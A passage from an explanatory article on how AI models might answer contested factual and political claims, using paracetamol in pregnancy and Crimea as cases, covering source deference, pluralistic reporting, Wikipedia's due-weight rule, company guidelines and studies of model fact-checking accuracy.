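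The researchers first ran each test without naming any sources. They then attributed one table to, say, a civil registry and the other to a social media user, and measured how the probability of each answer changed. A rise from 50% without sources to 80% with the registry's support, for example, was a shift of 30 percentage points. They used 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour tables in a particular position.

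Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

Repetition could reverse the ranking. The researchers set one government source against social media users in three ways:

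| What supported the rival answer | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate but identical table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, both named above one table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, even when both copies came from the same user. Adding a second user made little difference unless the table was repeated. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, which is close to the mistake Goldman warned about. A search for paracetamol and autism could easily return ten news pages repeating the president's warning and one page with the FDA's letter.

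Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by further training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

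Most models also seldom chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers added that option, although the person was invented and there was no way to know which of the two conflicting tables was right. OLMo-2 32B gave the option a probability of 0.2%.

These results may not carry over to the products people use now. The models are older and mostly small, the questions were in English, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step. The study also didn't compare one government source with another, so it can't show whether a model would favour the FDA over the EMA, only that it would probably favour either over an anonymous user. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the ranking. They consider trust in institutions generally good but point out that lobbyists and other interests can capture institutions.

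### America.gov and the president

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that comes close to applying the national rule in pure form. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites. It is advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources".

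The official sources contradicted the president. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that on its first day the America.gov chatbot found no sign in federal sources that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election, which Trump says he won. It also said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice and that Trump had been elected twice. Trump said at the launch that he was the first president to give up his salary, but the chatbot named three earlier presidents who had refused theirs.

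While Trump was still speaking, the chatbot began to refuse "political questions", including whether he had been impeached. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the next morning the chatbot refused to tell a reporter who had won in 2020, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had. By the time the article appeared that day, the reporter was also getting the answer that Biden had won. The chatbot continued to contradict Trump on other subjects. When asked whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever, it answered no and cited official price data, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

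Nobody outside the project seems to know why the answers changed. Someone may have edited the hidden instructions, but a former government technology official told Lotz that there could be innocent reasons. The models may treat questions about elections as borderline political, so that whether they answer varies by chance, and Gemini and Grok may handle such questions differently. The site also reuses some answers for up to two hours. The White House said only that the service would "continue to be updated".

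The case shows that "follow the user's government" is an incomplete rule, because the developer also has to specify which part of the government it means. Ranking official records above politicians' remarks would give the correct answer to the election question, and would also favour the FDA's letter on paracetamol over the president's warning.

That ranking works only while the records are sound. The government rewrote the CDC's page on vaccines and autism, which is an official record. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) points out that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy oversees, including the CDC. Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions on subjects including autism and vaccines, and found that it got some right and others wrong.

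### The rules applied to the two claims

| Whom the model follows | "Taking paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism" | "Crimea is part of Russia" |
|---|---|---|
| The user's national authority | Right in Britain and Italy; two answers in the United States | "Yes" in Russia, "no" in Ukraine, unclear in many other countries |
| An international body | Right, though cautiously worded | "No" on legal status; a separate finding on who governs |
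| Independent fact-checkers | Right, though sometimes overstated | No verdict on legal status |
| The majority | Right, if it counts regulators | Depends on who votes and how abstentions count |
| Specialists | Right, though individual experts differ | "No" on legal status |

Four of the five rules reject the paracetamol claim, and the national rule also rejects it outside the United States. The claim is an easy test, though, because nearly every competent body agrees about it. For American users, the national rule gives conflicting answers. A model that followed the FDA would answer that causation is unproven, while one that followed Trump would warn of a greatly increased risk. A model that followed the health secretary would have given different answers in September and October 2025. In August 2026, Yandell, McDonald and colleagues criticised his account of the science on the drug in *RFK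 Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (2026).

A model should also be careful about deferring to fact-checkers and specialists. Dubawa's headline exaggerated what WHO had said, and a model that adopted it would have repeated the exaggeration. Obstetricians' organisations still recommend paracetamol for fever in pregnancy, but some epidemiologists who study environmental exposures take the possible link more seriously. A developer that picks the obstetricians gets the better answer here, but it should have a reason for picking them besides having expected that answer.

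Deferring to national authorities works worst for Crimea. The model would give opposite answers in Moscow and Kyiv, without mentioning in either place that anyone disagrees. In Brazil and India, whose governments abstained in the 2014 UN vote on Crimea, it's not clear what the model should say.

International bodies do better, but only because they have answered different questions. The General Assembly addressed legal status, and the European Court of Human Rights addressed control. A model that deferred to the Assembly alone might answer "no", which is a good answer about legal status but a bad one for somebody planning a trip there, who needs to know that Russian officials control entry.

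The result of a majority rule depends on which countries the model counts. In 2014, 100 countries affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity, which was 90% of those voting for or against but only 52% of the UN's 193 members. The resolution of February 2025 got 93 votes, or 48% of members, so a model that required a majority of all members would no longer have had an answer. Some governments may have changed their votes because of what that resolution said about the war as a whole. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help much here, because it assumes that voters independently try to find the right answer, and governments vote with allies and trade in mind.

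Most international lawyers outside Russia consider its annexation of Crimea unlawful, so the rule of deferring to specialists gives a clear answer on legal status. Russian lawyers who defend the annexation may be sincere, but arguing the opposite in public can lead to prosecution in Russia, so their agreement is weak evidence. The legal answer doesn't cover who runs Crimea, which can be established without specialists.

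## Reporting the rival positions

A developer that wants its model to defer to an authority has to pick one, and for Crimea most choices work badly. Pluralistic reporting avoids this choice because the model sets out who holds which position without saying who is right. For the Gulf of Mexico, one sentence saying who uses which name is enough. Most disputes take more work, because the model has to decide which positions to include, whom to attribute them to, how to order them and how much space to give each.

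### Building the list

Governments' positions are the easiest to find because governments publish them, but a list of those positions can leave out the people who live in the disputed place. In Crimea, the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, called for a boycott of the 2014 referendum, and Russia banned it in 2016. An answer that gives only the Russian and Ukrainian governments' views omits the Crimean Tatars. A longer list isn't always better, though. An answer about paracetamol should cover the European Medicines Agency's position, but it doesn't need to include the opinions of podcast hosts.

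An answer can mislead by attributing an undisputed fact to one side, as in "Russia says it governs Crimea", or by stating one side's interpretation as fact, as in "the referendum showed that Crimeans wanted to join Russia". Short quotations can also suggest a dispute that doesn't exist. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (Ben Saad, Barki and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the American announcement of September 2025. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called paracetamol's role in pregnancy "safe", and the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine called the evidence of harm "simply inconclusive". Side by side, those words look like a disagreement, but both organisations were defending the drug.

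The order of the positions and the space each one gets are harder to get right because no choice is neutral. A model could begin with the most widely held position, the oldest, or the one from the user's own country. If it gives President Trump and his own drug regulator, the FDA, one sentence each, the answer looks balanced, but it makes his warning seem as well founded as the FDA's more guarded statement.

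### Three meanings of "pluralistic"

Researchers use the word "pluralistic" for several behaviours. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three of them. A model has Overton pluralism if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a list or combined in one reply. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully answer from a perspective the user chooses, such as a school of philosophy or a political party. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

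Pluralistic reporting is closest to Overton pluralism, but it also names who holds each position. It therefore depends on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues accept an answer if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Because either condition is enough, Trump's warning about paracetamol would count as reasonable if enough people believed it, whatever the sibling studies had found. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they add that models of the time struggled to do this.

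Steerability helps a student who wants to hear the Russian case for the annexation as a Russian lawyer would make it. It doesn't determine what the model should tell someone who hasn't asked for a particular perspective.

Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it would be a strange way to answer a question about medicine. If 30% of a population believed that paracetamol causes autism, the model would tell three users in ten that it does, without telling them that other users got a different answer. The developer would also have to choose the population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and marginalised groups as candidates, and notes that opinions in any of them change over time.

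Even the reasonable range may differ between groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests defining a separate range for each group instead of one for everyone. This is more realistic, but a model that used a Russian range in Moscow and a Ukrainian one in Kyiv would again be giving each country its own version.

### How much of the range models cover

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models cover different viewpoints by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a set of 60, on subjects such as gun control, religion and family life. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated eight models' answers from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). Software then grouped people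 who had voted alike. A model counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered two of them would score 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights viewpoints by how many people hold them. If 61% and 5% of participants held the two viewpoints covered, the answer's weighted score would be 0.66.

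The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 across the 60 questions. A model that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored 0.169, which implies about six groups on a typical question. The real models therefore satisfied two or three. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models had covered it, the score was still only 0.687.

The models were all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A high score wouldn't show that an answer was accurate, because people can feel fully represented by an answer that repeats their mistake, which is why the researchers chose questions about values. They also report that the models with better coverage tended to seem more politically slanted in another study. But that comparison included only seven models, and a correlation of that size (−0.41) would turn up by chance more than a third of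 the time.

Mundada, Surana and Swaminathan (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models cover fewer views once a user has revealed a belief. A person who writes "I'm Ukrainian and I know Crimea is ours" may therefore get a narrower answer than one who asks about Crimea without stating a belief, although the study didn't test that case.

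People seem to like balanced answers, at least on questions of value. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive policy questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with one short paragraph for each side scored 0.68 among participants on the more conservative side of the issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and less than 0.5 with the other. Each side therefore approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers in its favour, except on issues where some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant, for example, wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about an answer on school vouchers.

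Stray and colleagues deliberately left out factual questions, such as whether climate change is happening. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence for giving a balanced answer to "should Ukraine accept the loss of Crimea in return for peace?" than for giving one to a question about what paracetamol does.

### Asmolov's case for competing interpretations

Asmolov gives a political argument for pluralism in his July 2026 commentary, which also covers state-run fact-checkers. Governments increasingly want their own AI models. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for sovereign national models in its 2024 and 2025 declarations. He argues that if each country's fact-checkers come to rely on its national model, the models will produce incompatible verdicts, and people in different countries will lose the shared facts they need to argue at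 all. Democracies could contribute to this too, because their national models would also contain their own assumptions.

He thinks better verdicts wouldn't solve the problem. Studies find that corrections have modest effects, and people often reject those that threaten their political identity. In a war, each side has fact-checkers who give it reasons to dismiss the other. So he wants AI to set out the competing interpretations, the assumptions behind them and any common ground, such as the suffering both sides describe in a war, instead of judging who is right. He expects governments to find such a system harder to exploit, because it gives no final verdict for them to control.

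Asmolov wants to encourage an attitude he calls ambivalence, a term he takes from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman. He distinguishes it from relativism, which treats all the accounts as equally valid. Someone who accepts ambivalence can hold that one account of an event is false and still recognise that people's interpretations of the event rest on loyalties and moral views that no fact-check can settle. For example, it is a fact that the Russian army entered Crimea in 2014, but whether it was rescuing a Russian-speaking population or seizing a neighbour's land depends partly on such views and partly on evidence about how much danger that population was in.

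If a model reports every official position, a state can get its claim into the answer by issuing a verdict. Russian officials say that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged, and such a model would report that statement next to the findings of the investigators who documented the killings. The state benefits even if readers conclude only that the two sides disagree. It can also set up several organisations that all reach the same verdict, and the network that TASS helped to found in Moscow shows how easy this is. Pluralistic reporting may therefore be easier to exploit than Asmolov expects, because getting a verdict listed takes less effort than gaining control of an arbiter who decides which verdict is right.

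Asmolov recognises part of this difficulty. He proposes that answers separate verifiable claims, contested interpretations and underlying assumptions, so that a falsehood can't pass as one more point of view. This would work for the Bucha killings, because whether soldiers killed those civilians is a verifiable question. These layers are the best part of his proposal, but someone has to decide which layer each claim belongs in. Pluralistic reporting was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement, and a government that disputes the killings will also dispute how the claims are sorted.

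He describes the whole idea as exploratory and largely untested, and asks for experiments with real users.

### What two opposing quotations do to readers

Psychologists have tested a simpler form of pluralism, the news report that quotes one expert on each side. Such reports risk false balance. In the late 1990s and 2000s, many journalists gave the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism equal standing with the evidence against it. Ben Saad and colleagues list this among the communication failures that they think the paracetamol announcement repeated.

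An obvious remedy is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether exact numbers are enough. In one study, 402 Americans each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. For example, 93% of the panel agreed with a statement on a carbon tax and 2% disagreed, but each side got one comment.

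When there was a strong consensus among the economists, the comments made people see less agreement. They also made people less likely to think the panel agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the two statements that divided the panel.

Koehler ran three similar studies with film reviews, on 195, 300 and 301 people. Participants saw how many critics had liked each film, and some also read the most positive and the most negative review. Those who read the reviews were slightly worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The first effect was tiny in practice, with the average gap between the two kinds of film shrinking from 35.4 points out of 100 to 34.3. The largest effect came in the study that had people rate each review, which made them pay attention to it. In that study, the opposing reviews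 also lowered people's sense of how much critics agree in general, by about one standard deviation.

Everyone in these studies saw the numbers, so Koehler can't say how much the numbers helped, only that they didn't remove the distortion. A plain statement of the consensus seems to help. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of expert agreement, even when the mainstream view appeared with it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, people gave the contrarians less weight if they also read a statement stressing the broad consensus.

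Journalism researchers call this weight-of-evidence reporting. The reporter finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tells the audience, without ruling on the truth. One way to convey this balance is through the number of speakers on each side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested this approach in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, with three experiments on 887 people, nearly all of them German students. Participants watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. In some versions three supporters of the vaccine faced three opponents, and in others five supporters faced one.

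| What the researchers varied | Effect on the damage done by the opponents |
|---|---|
| Five supporters against one opponent, instead of three against three | No detectable reduction |
| A warning about false balance before the discussion | Small reduction |
| A supporter rebutting the opponent's arguments | Larger reduction |

The warning accounted for 3.7% of the otherwise unexplained variation in how people's intention to get vaccinated changed in the second experiment and 1.8% in the third, while the rebuttal accounted for 7.8% and 12.9%. These experiments used a television debate, which differs from a chatbot's answer, and people may care less about a disease that doesn't exist. Still, the results suggest that a model can't fix a misleading list just by adding more agencies to the better-supported side. Replying to the weaker claim would probably do more, though the model would then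 be doing more than reporting the positions.

Models don't seem to fall into false balance easily on their own. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) began with the expectation that they would retreat into "both sides" language when a user doubted settled science, but found that this was not the main way they failed. The risk may therefore come mostly from a developer who tells the model to present every position.

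### Due weight on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers have dealt with this problem for more than two decades, on almost every subject. Their neutrality policy requires articles to represent all significant viewpoints published in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources, a principle editors call due weight. Jimmy Wales, one of the site's founders, suggested a rough test in 2003. If most people in a field hold a view, an editor can easily cite standard reference works for it. If a significant minority holds it, the editor can easily name prominent supporters. If hardly anyone holds it, it doesn't belong in the general article, though it may have an article of its own. For example, the article on the Earth has no paragraph about modern flat-Earth believers.

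The policy measures a view's prominence in reliable sources and explicitly excludes its prominence among the general public. This distinguishes it from Overton pluralism as Sorensen and colleagues define it. A false belief about paracetamol doesn't get more space in the medical part of an article because millions of people have heard it from a president. The article can still report his remarks as a political event, since reliable sources covered them.

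This also makes it harder for a state to get its position listed by repeating it. Editors judge a state's verdict on Bucha by how reliable sources treat it, so publishing it on ten new state-run websites adds no weight. The verdict may still appear, but as a claim that investigators have rejected. Editors are also supposed to state uncontested facts in the encyclopaedia's own voice, without "according to", to avoid presenting them as opinions.

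How well the rule works depends on the choice of sources. English-language Wikipedia's editors have agreed not to use the Russian state broadcaster RT as a source for facts, a decision the Russian government would call biased. Ruwiki, a Russian site that began in 2023 as a copy of Russian-language Wikipedia, has rewritten passages about the war to match the government's account. The site looks much like the original, and its editors could claim to be giving due weight to the sources they consider reliable.

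A model that applies the rule also lacks the procedure that goes with it. Wikipedia's editors argue about weight on a public discussion page, often for months, and anyone can read or reopen the argument. A model assigns weight in seconds and keeps no such record. Because repeated text influences models, they could also give too much weight to a story that many sites have copied.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

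OpenAI's rules resemble due weight. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default. They should describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and give each one attention in proportion to the evidence for it. On moral questions where people widely disagree, such as whether to eat meat, they should present each notable view in reasonable detail and be willing to explain any viewpoint.

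Giving each position space "in proportion to the evidence" is clear enough for paracetamol. It offers less guidance for Crimea, because that dispute is mostly about which standards to apply. A model could treat it as a moral question and give both positions similar space, or as a legal one and give more space to the position that most international lawyers accept.

Anthropic calls its version even-handedness. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says Claude should treat different political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". The principle comes from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which also rules out false balance and asks Claude to say plainly what clear evidence shows. The constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules, so it gives no formula for how many positions to include or how much space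 to give each.

A model can cover political positions in equal depth without creating false balance on factual claims, as long as it keeps the two kinds of question separate. The paracetamol claim shows how they can be confused. Before September 2025, hardly anyone would have called it political. After a Republican president made the claim and his opponents attacked it, a model could wrongly treat it as a party dispute and give each side equal space, even though the studies had not changed.

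### The paired-prompt test

Anthropic tests even-handedness with pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides. One might ask for an essay on why the Democrats' health policy is better, and the other on why the Republicans' is. Another model compares the two answers. If Claude writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a single sentence for the other, the pair scores badly. The set contained 1,350 pairs on 150 topics when Anthropic published the method in November 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it has released newer models since.

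The design has an advantage over questionnaires about a model's opinions because it tests what people actually ask models to do. Anthropic has published the prompts and the method, so others can repeat the test. But the test compares the two answers with each other without checking either against the facts, so a model that invented a statistic for each party could do very well.

Stray and colleagues criticise the tests that AI companies use because all of them consider only the American divide between liberals and conservatives. Even within the United States, that divide fits some issues poorly. In their data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether people were liberal or conservative.

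A fairness test that pairs Democratic and Republican positions is even less suited to disputes between countries. Democrats and Republicans argue about how much help to send Ukraine, but few politicians in either party argue that Crimea is lawfully Russian. A model could be fair to both parties and still leave out Russia's case or state it badly. The dispute over the Gulf of Mexico's name is between the US government and Mexico, and the paracetamol dispute is between the US president and most of the world's drug regulators, including, to some extent, his own. A high score on the test doesn't show how a model handles any of these disputes. It also doesn't show whether the model is equally fair in Russian and in Ukrainian, and the language of a question is known to change answers about the war.

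Researchers could build an international version. They could ask a model, in several languages, for the best case for Russia's claim to Crimea and the best case for Ukraine's, then have people from both countries and from countries that abstained at the UN compare the results. They would also need to fact-check the answers separately. Equal length would be the wrong target for some pairs, such as the case that the Bucha killings were staged and the case that they were real.

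### Both claims, answered pluralistically

A model that simply collected positions on whether taking paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism might answer like this:

> In September 2025 President Trump said the drug can be associated with a greatly increased risk of autism, and the FDA said it may be associated with an increased risk. Ninety-one scientists called for precautionary action in 2021. The European and British regulators say they have found no evidence that it causes autism, and WHO says there is no conclusive evidence of a link.

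Every sentence is accurate, and the answer is bad. A pregnant woman with a fever would probably conclude that experts are split down the middle, three against three. With due weight, and the shared position first, the answer improves a good deal:

The European and British drug regulators have found no evidence that paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism, and the American regulator, the FDA, says that a causal link has not been established. President Trump gave a much stronger warning in September 2025. The regulators differ mainly on mild fevers, for which the FDA suggests considering less paracetamol, while the British regulator warns that untreated fever can harm the baby.

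This answer is useful, and a model could give the same one in Chicago and Milan. But it is good because the regulators happen to be roughly right. It mentions no studies, so it gives someone who distrusts the regulators no reason to believe them. The same method would have produced a worse answer about vaccines and autism after the CDC rewrote its page, even though the evidence hadn't changed.

For the claim that Crimea is part of Russia, the method works much better:

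> Russia has governed Crimea since 2014. Russia and Ukraine both list Crimea as their own territory in their constitutions. Russia argues that Crimeans exercised a right to self-determination in a referendum. Ukraine rejects the vote, which took place under Russian military occupation. The Mejlis, which represents the Crimean Tatars, called for a boycott. In 2014 the UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions.

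Most of what a reader needs here is an accurate report of the positions: what each constitution provides, how states voted and what each side argues. If a state issues a new declaration about its own borders, that is another position to report. The model can give the same reply in Moscow, Kyiv and Brasília, which it couldn't do if it deferred to national authorities.

The answer also states some facts without attributing them to either side. Its first sentence says who governs Crimea, and the answer refers to military occupation, a description Russia would reject. If the model had attributed both to Ukraine, the answer would have looked more neutral but been less accurate. The answer doesn't say whether the annexation was lawful. If a user asks that directly, the model should say that most international lawyers outside Russia think it was not, and some users would want to know why.

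## Starting from the evidence

Pluralistic reporting gives a sceptic no reason to believe the authorities it quotes. In evidence-first answering, the model first states what the studies support and how strongly, then reports what the agencies think. The answer depends less on any one agency and much more on how well the model interprets research.

### The procedure

The model begins by splitting the claim into parts that can be right or wrong separately. "Taking paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism" has at least two parts. The first is that children whose mothers took the drug are diagnosed with autism more often, which many studies have found, and the second is that the drug is the reason. A model that doesn't separate them can easily mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second.

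Next the model looks for primary evidence on each part, such as the study, court judgment, voting record or legal text, rather than a summary of it. It can then see when a headline exaggerates, or when several headlines describe the same research, as on the White House's list.

The model then checks how each study could have gone wrong, whether other studies share the flaw, and how large an effect they could have missed. In the large Swedish study of siblings, the hazard ratio for autism was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. At face value, this makes an increase of more than 4% unlikely. About 1.3% of the children whose mothers had no recorded use were diagnosed with autism by age ten, so a 4% increase would mean roughly five extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. Because the Swedish records missed many women who took the drug, the true upper limit is probably somewhat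 higher.

The fourth step is to state a conclusion and how confident the model is in it. Words alone can mislead, because the UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 80% to 95%. A model should also separate how probable something is from how good the evidence is. When the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin for COVID-19 with "low confidence", it was warning that modest new evidence could change its view.

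The model reports which authorities disagree, and why, only after explaining what the studies found. It's more useful to tell a pregnant woman that the FDA and the European regulator differ mainly over mild fevers than to tell her only that they disagree. Giving her the findings first also reduces the risk of false balance.

### Parts that no evidence can settle

Some questions lack an answer only because the records are poor. Nobody has a reliable turnout figure for the 2014 referendum in Crimea, for example, but a true figure exists. The model can give the competing estimates and their sources. Better records would not settle whether Russia's constitution or Ukraine's should decide whose territory Crimea is, because that is a question about which rules apply.

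For parts like this, the procedure gives an answer under each set of rules and doesn't pretend that the evidence chooses between them:

| Part of "Crimea is part of Russia" | What could settle it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Russia governs Crimea | Who runs the courts, police and border | Yes, since 2014 |
| Russian law counts it as Russian | The text of Russia's constitution | Yes |
| Ukrainian law counts it as Russian | The text of Ukraine's constitution | No |
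| The annexation was lawful under international law | Legal argument, or a court with jurisdiction | No, according to most specialists outside Russia |
| Crimea ought to be part of Russia | Nothing, since it depends on values | The model reports the arguments |

Whether Russia's annexation of Crimea was lawful is hard to settle from the evidence alone. It's more than a matter of opinion, because the UN Charter forbids states to use force against another state's territory, and the presence of Russian soldiers in 2014 bears directly on whether Russia broke that rule. But no court has ruled on the annexation in a case that binds both Russia and Ukraine. The model can set out the facts and the rule, but it has to rely partly on lawyers for how the rule applies to the facts.

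A factual question doesn't belong in this category just because a government disputes the answer. The CDC rewrote its page about whether vaccines cause autism, but studies can still answer that question.

### How often models get facts wrong

In May 2026, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues asked four leading models 3,135 questions about politics and current events, with web search available (*NewsBench*, 2026). Software split each answer into separate checkable claims, and an AI judge checked each one, searching the web where necessary.

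| Model | Average claims per answer | Claims judged false | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |

Nearly all the individual claims passed, but an answer with 17 claims can be wrong on any one of them. The ranking needs caution because all four companies have since released newer models, and because the judge was built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was therefore partly judging its own answers, and a model will probably miss mistakes that it would make itself. The judge also rejected some claims that human experts accepted, so the true error rates may be a little lower.

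The experts didn't agree with one another very well either. Wilde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Specialists with fact-checking experience scored only 0.39 on whether a claim was true or false (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). Experts scored 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, which sounds much harder to judge.

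Most of the differences over facts came from how strictly the experts applied the standard. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts can find the same official statements and still disagree about whether they add up to "most states". A model can avoid this disagreement by reporting how many governments have said this about the Council, which is one reason to describe the evidence instead of labelling the claim.

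### Finding the evidence and weighing it

Early tests mostly had models judge claims from memory. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. The best, GPT-4o, was right 73% of the time but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Those models are now obsolete, and newer tests suggest that accuracy depends a good deal on what sources the model can read.

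In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced documents retrieved by software with evidence selected by people. On a set of climate claims from social media, the two Llama models in the study were less accurate with the results of a basic keyword search than with no documents at all. However, the wording of those claims may have revealed some of the answers, which would inflate the accuracy of a system that read only the claim.

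A model can label claims very accurately when it is given a fact-checker's verdict. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. It scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each of PolitiFact's six labels. Standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, and web search helped moderately. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models needed only to find the right summary and copy its verdict. The high score is therefore good evidence that models can defer to a fact-checker, but weak evidence that they can weigh evidence themselves.

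Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested only how models weigh evidence. They gave four open-weight models the same evidence on 300 claims, mixed with passages about other claims. A small model was right on 186 claims, and a larger one from the same family on only 156. The larger model declined to decide much more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. The small model's score rose to 196 when they asked it five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict.

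When the researchers removed the relevant passages, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have come from memory, but an evidence-first answer shouldn't present a memory as if the documents supported it. The leading commercial models may do better. Still, Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in a recent competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, and authorities are most likely to disagree on those claims.

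Stronger models show a similar pattern on climate science. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented a report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, on 16 November 2026. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly (allAfrica, 2026). When asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim, which is the third step of the procedure, the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time. In a comparison of five models, average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so the method would work less well in some countries than in others.

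A model's average accuracy can also hide errors on the claims that matter most. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had six models check 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were worse at checking claims that directly answered the question than supplementary details. A model might get the date of the FDA's announcement right but misread what the announcement says about causation.

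A model that has the right document can still misreport it. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a text they were given. The errors were additions that the text didn't support.

Breaking news is harder still, because there may be no reliable evidence to retrieve. In the first five months of a trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors by chatbots. Most of the models it tested identified an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. Some gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's article, but only after someone had done the original checking.

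### When the documents conflict

A search on a disputed claim usually brings back pages that contradict each other. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, convert each retrieved passage into an amount of evidence for each possible answer. Depending on how uncertain the combined result is, their system answers directly, describes the conflict, or declines to answer. The standard mathematics behind such systems is short. If there are K possible answers:

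S = K + total evidence

belief in an answer = evidence for that answer ÷ S

uncertainty = K ÷ S

Suppose the two possible answers are that a drug causes a condition and that it doesn't:

| Evidence that it does | Evidence that it doesn't | Belief that it does | Belief that it doesn't | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
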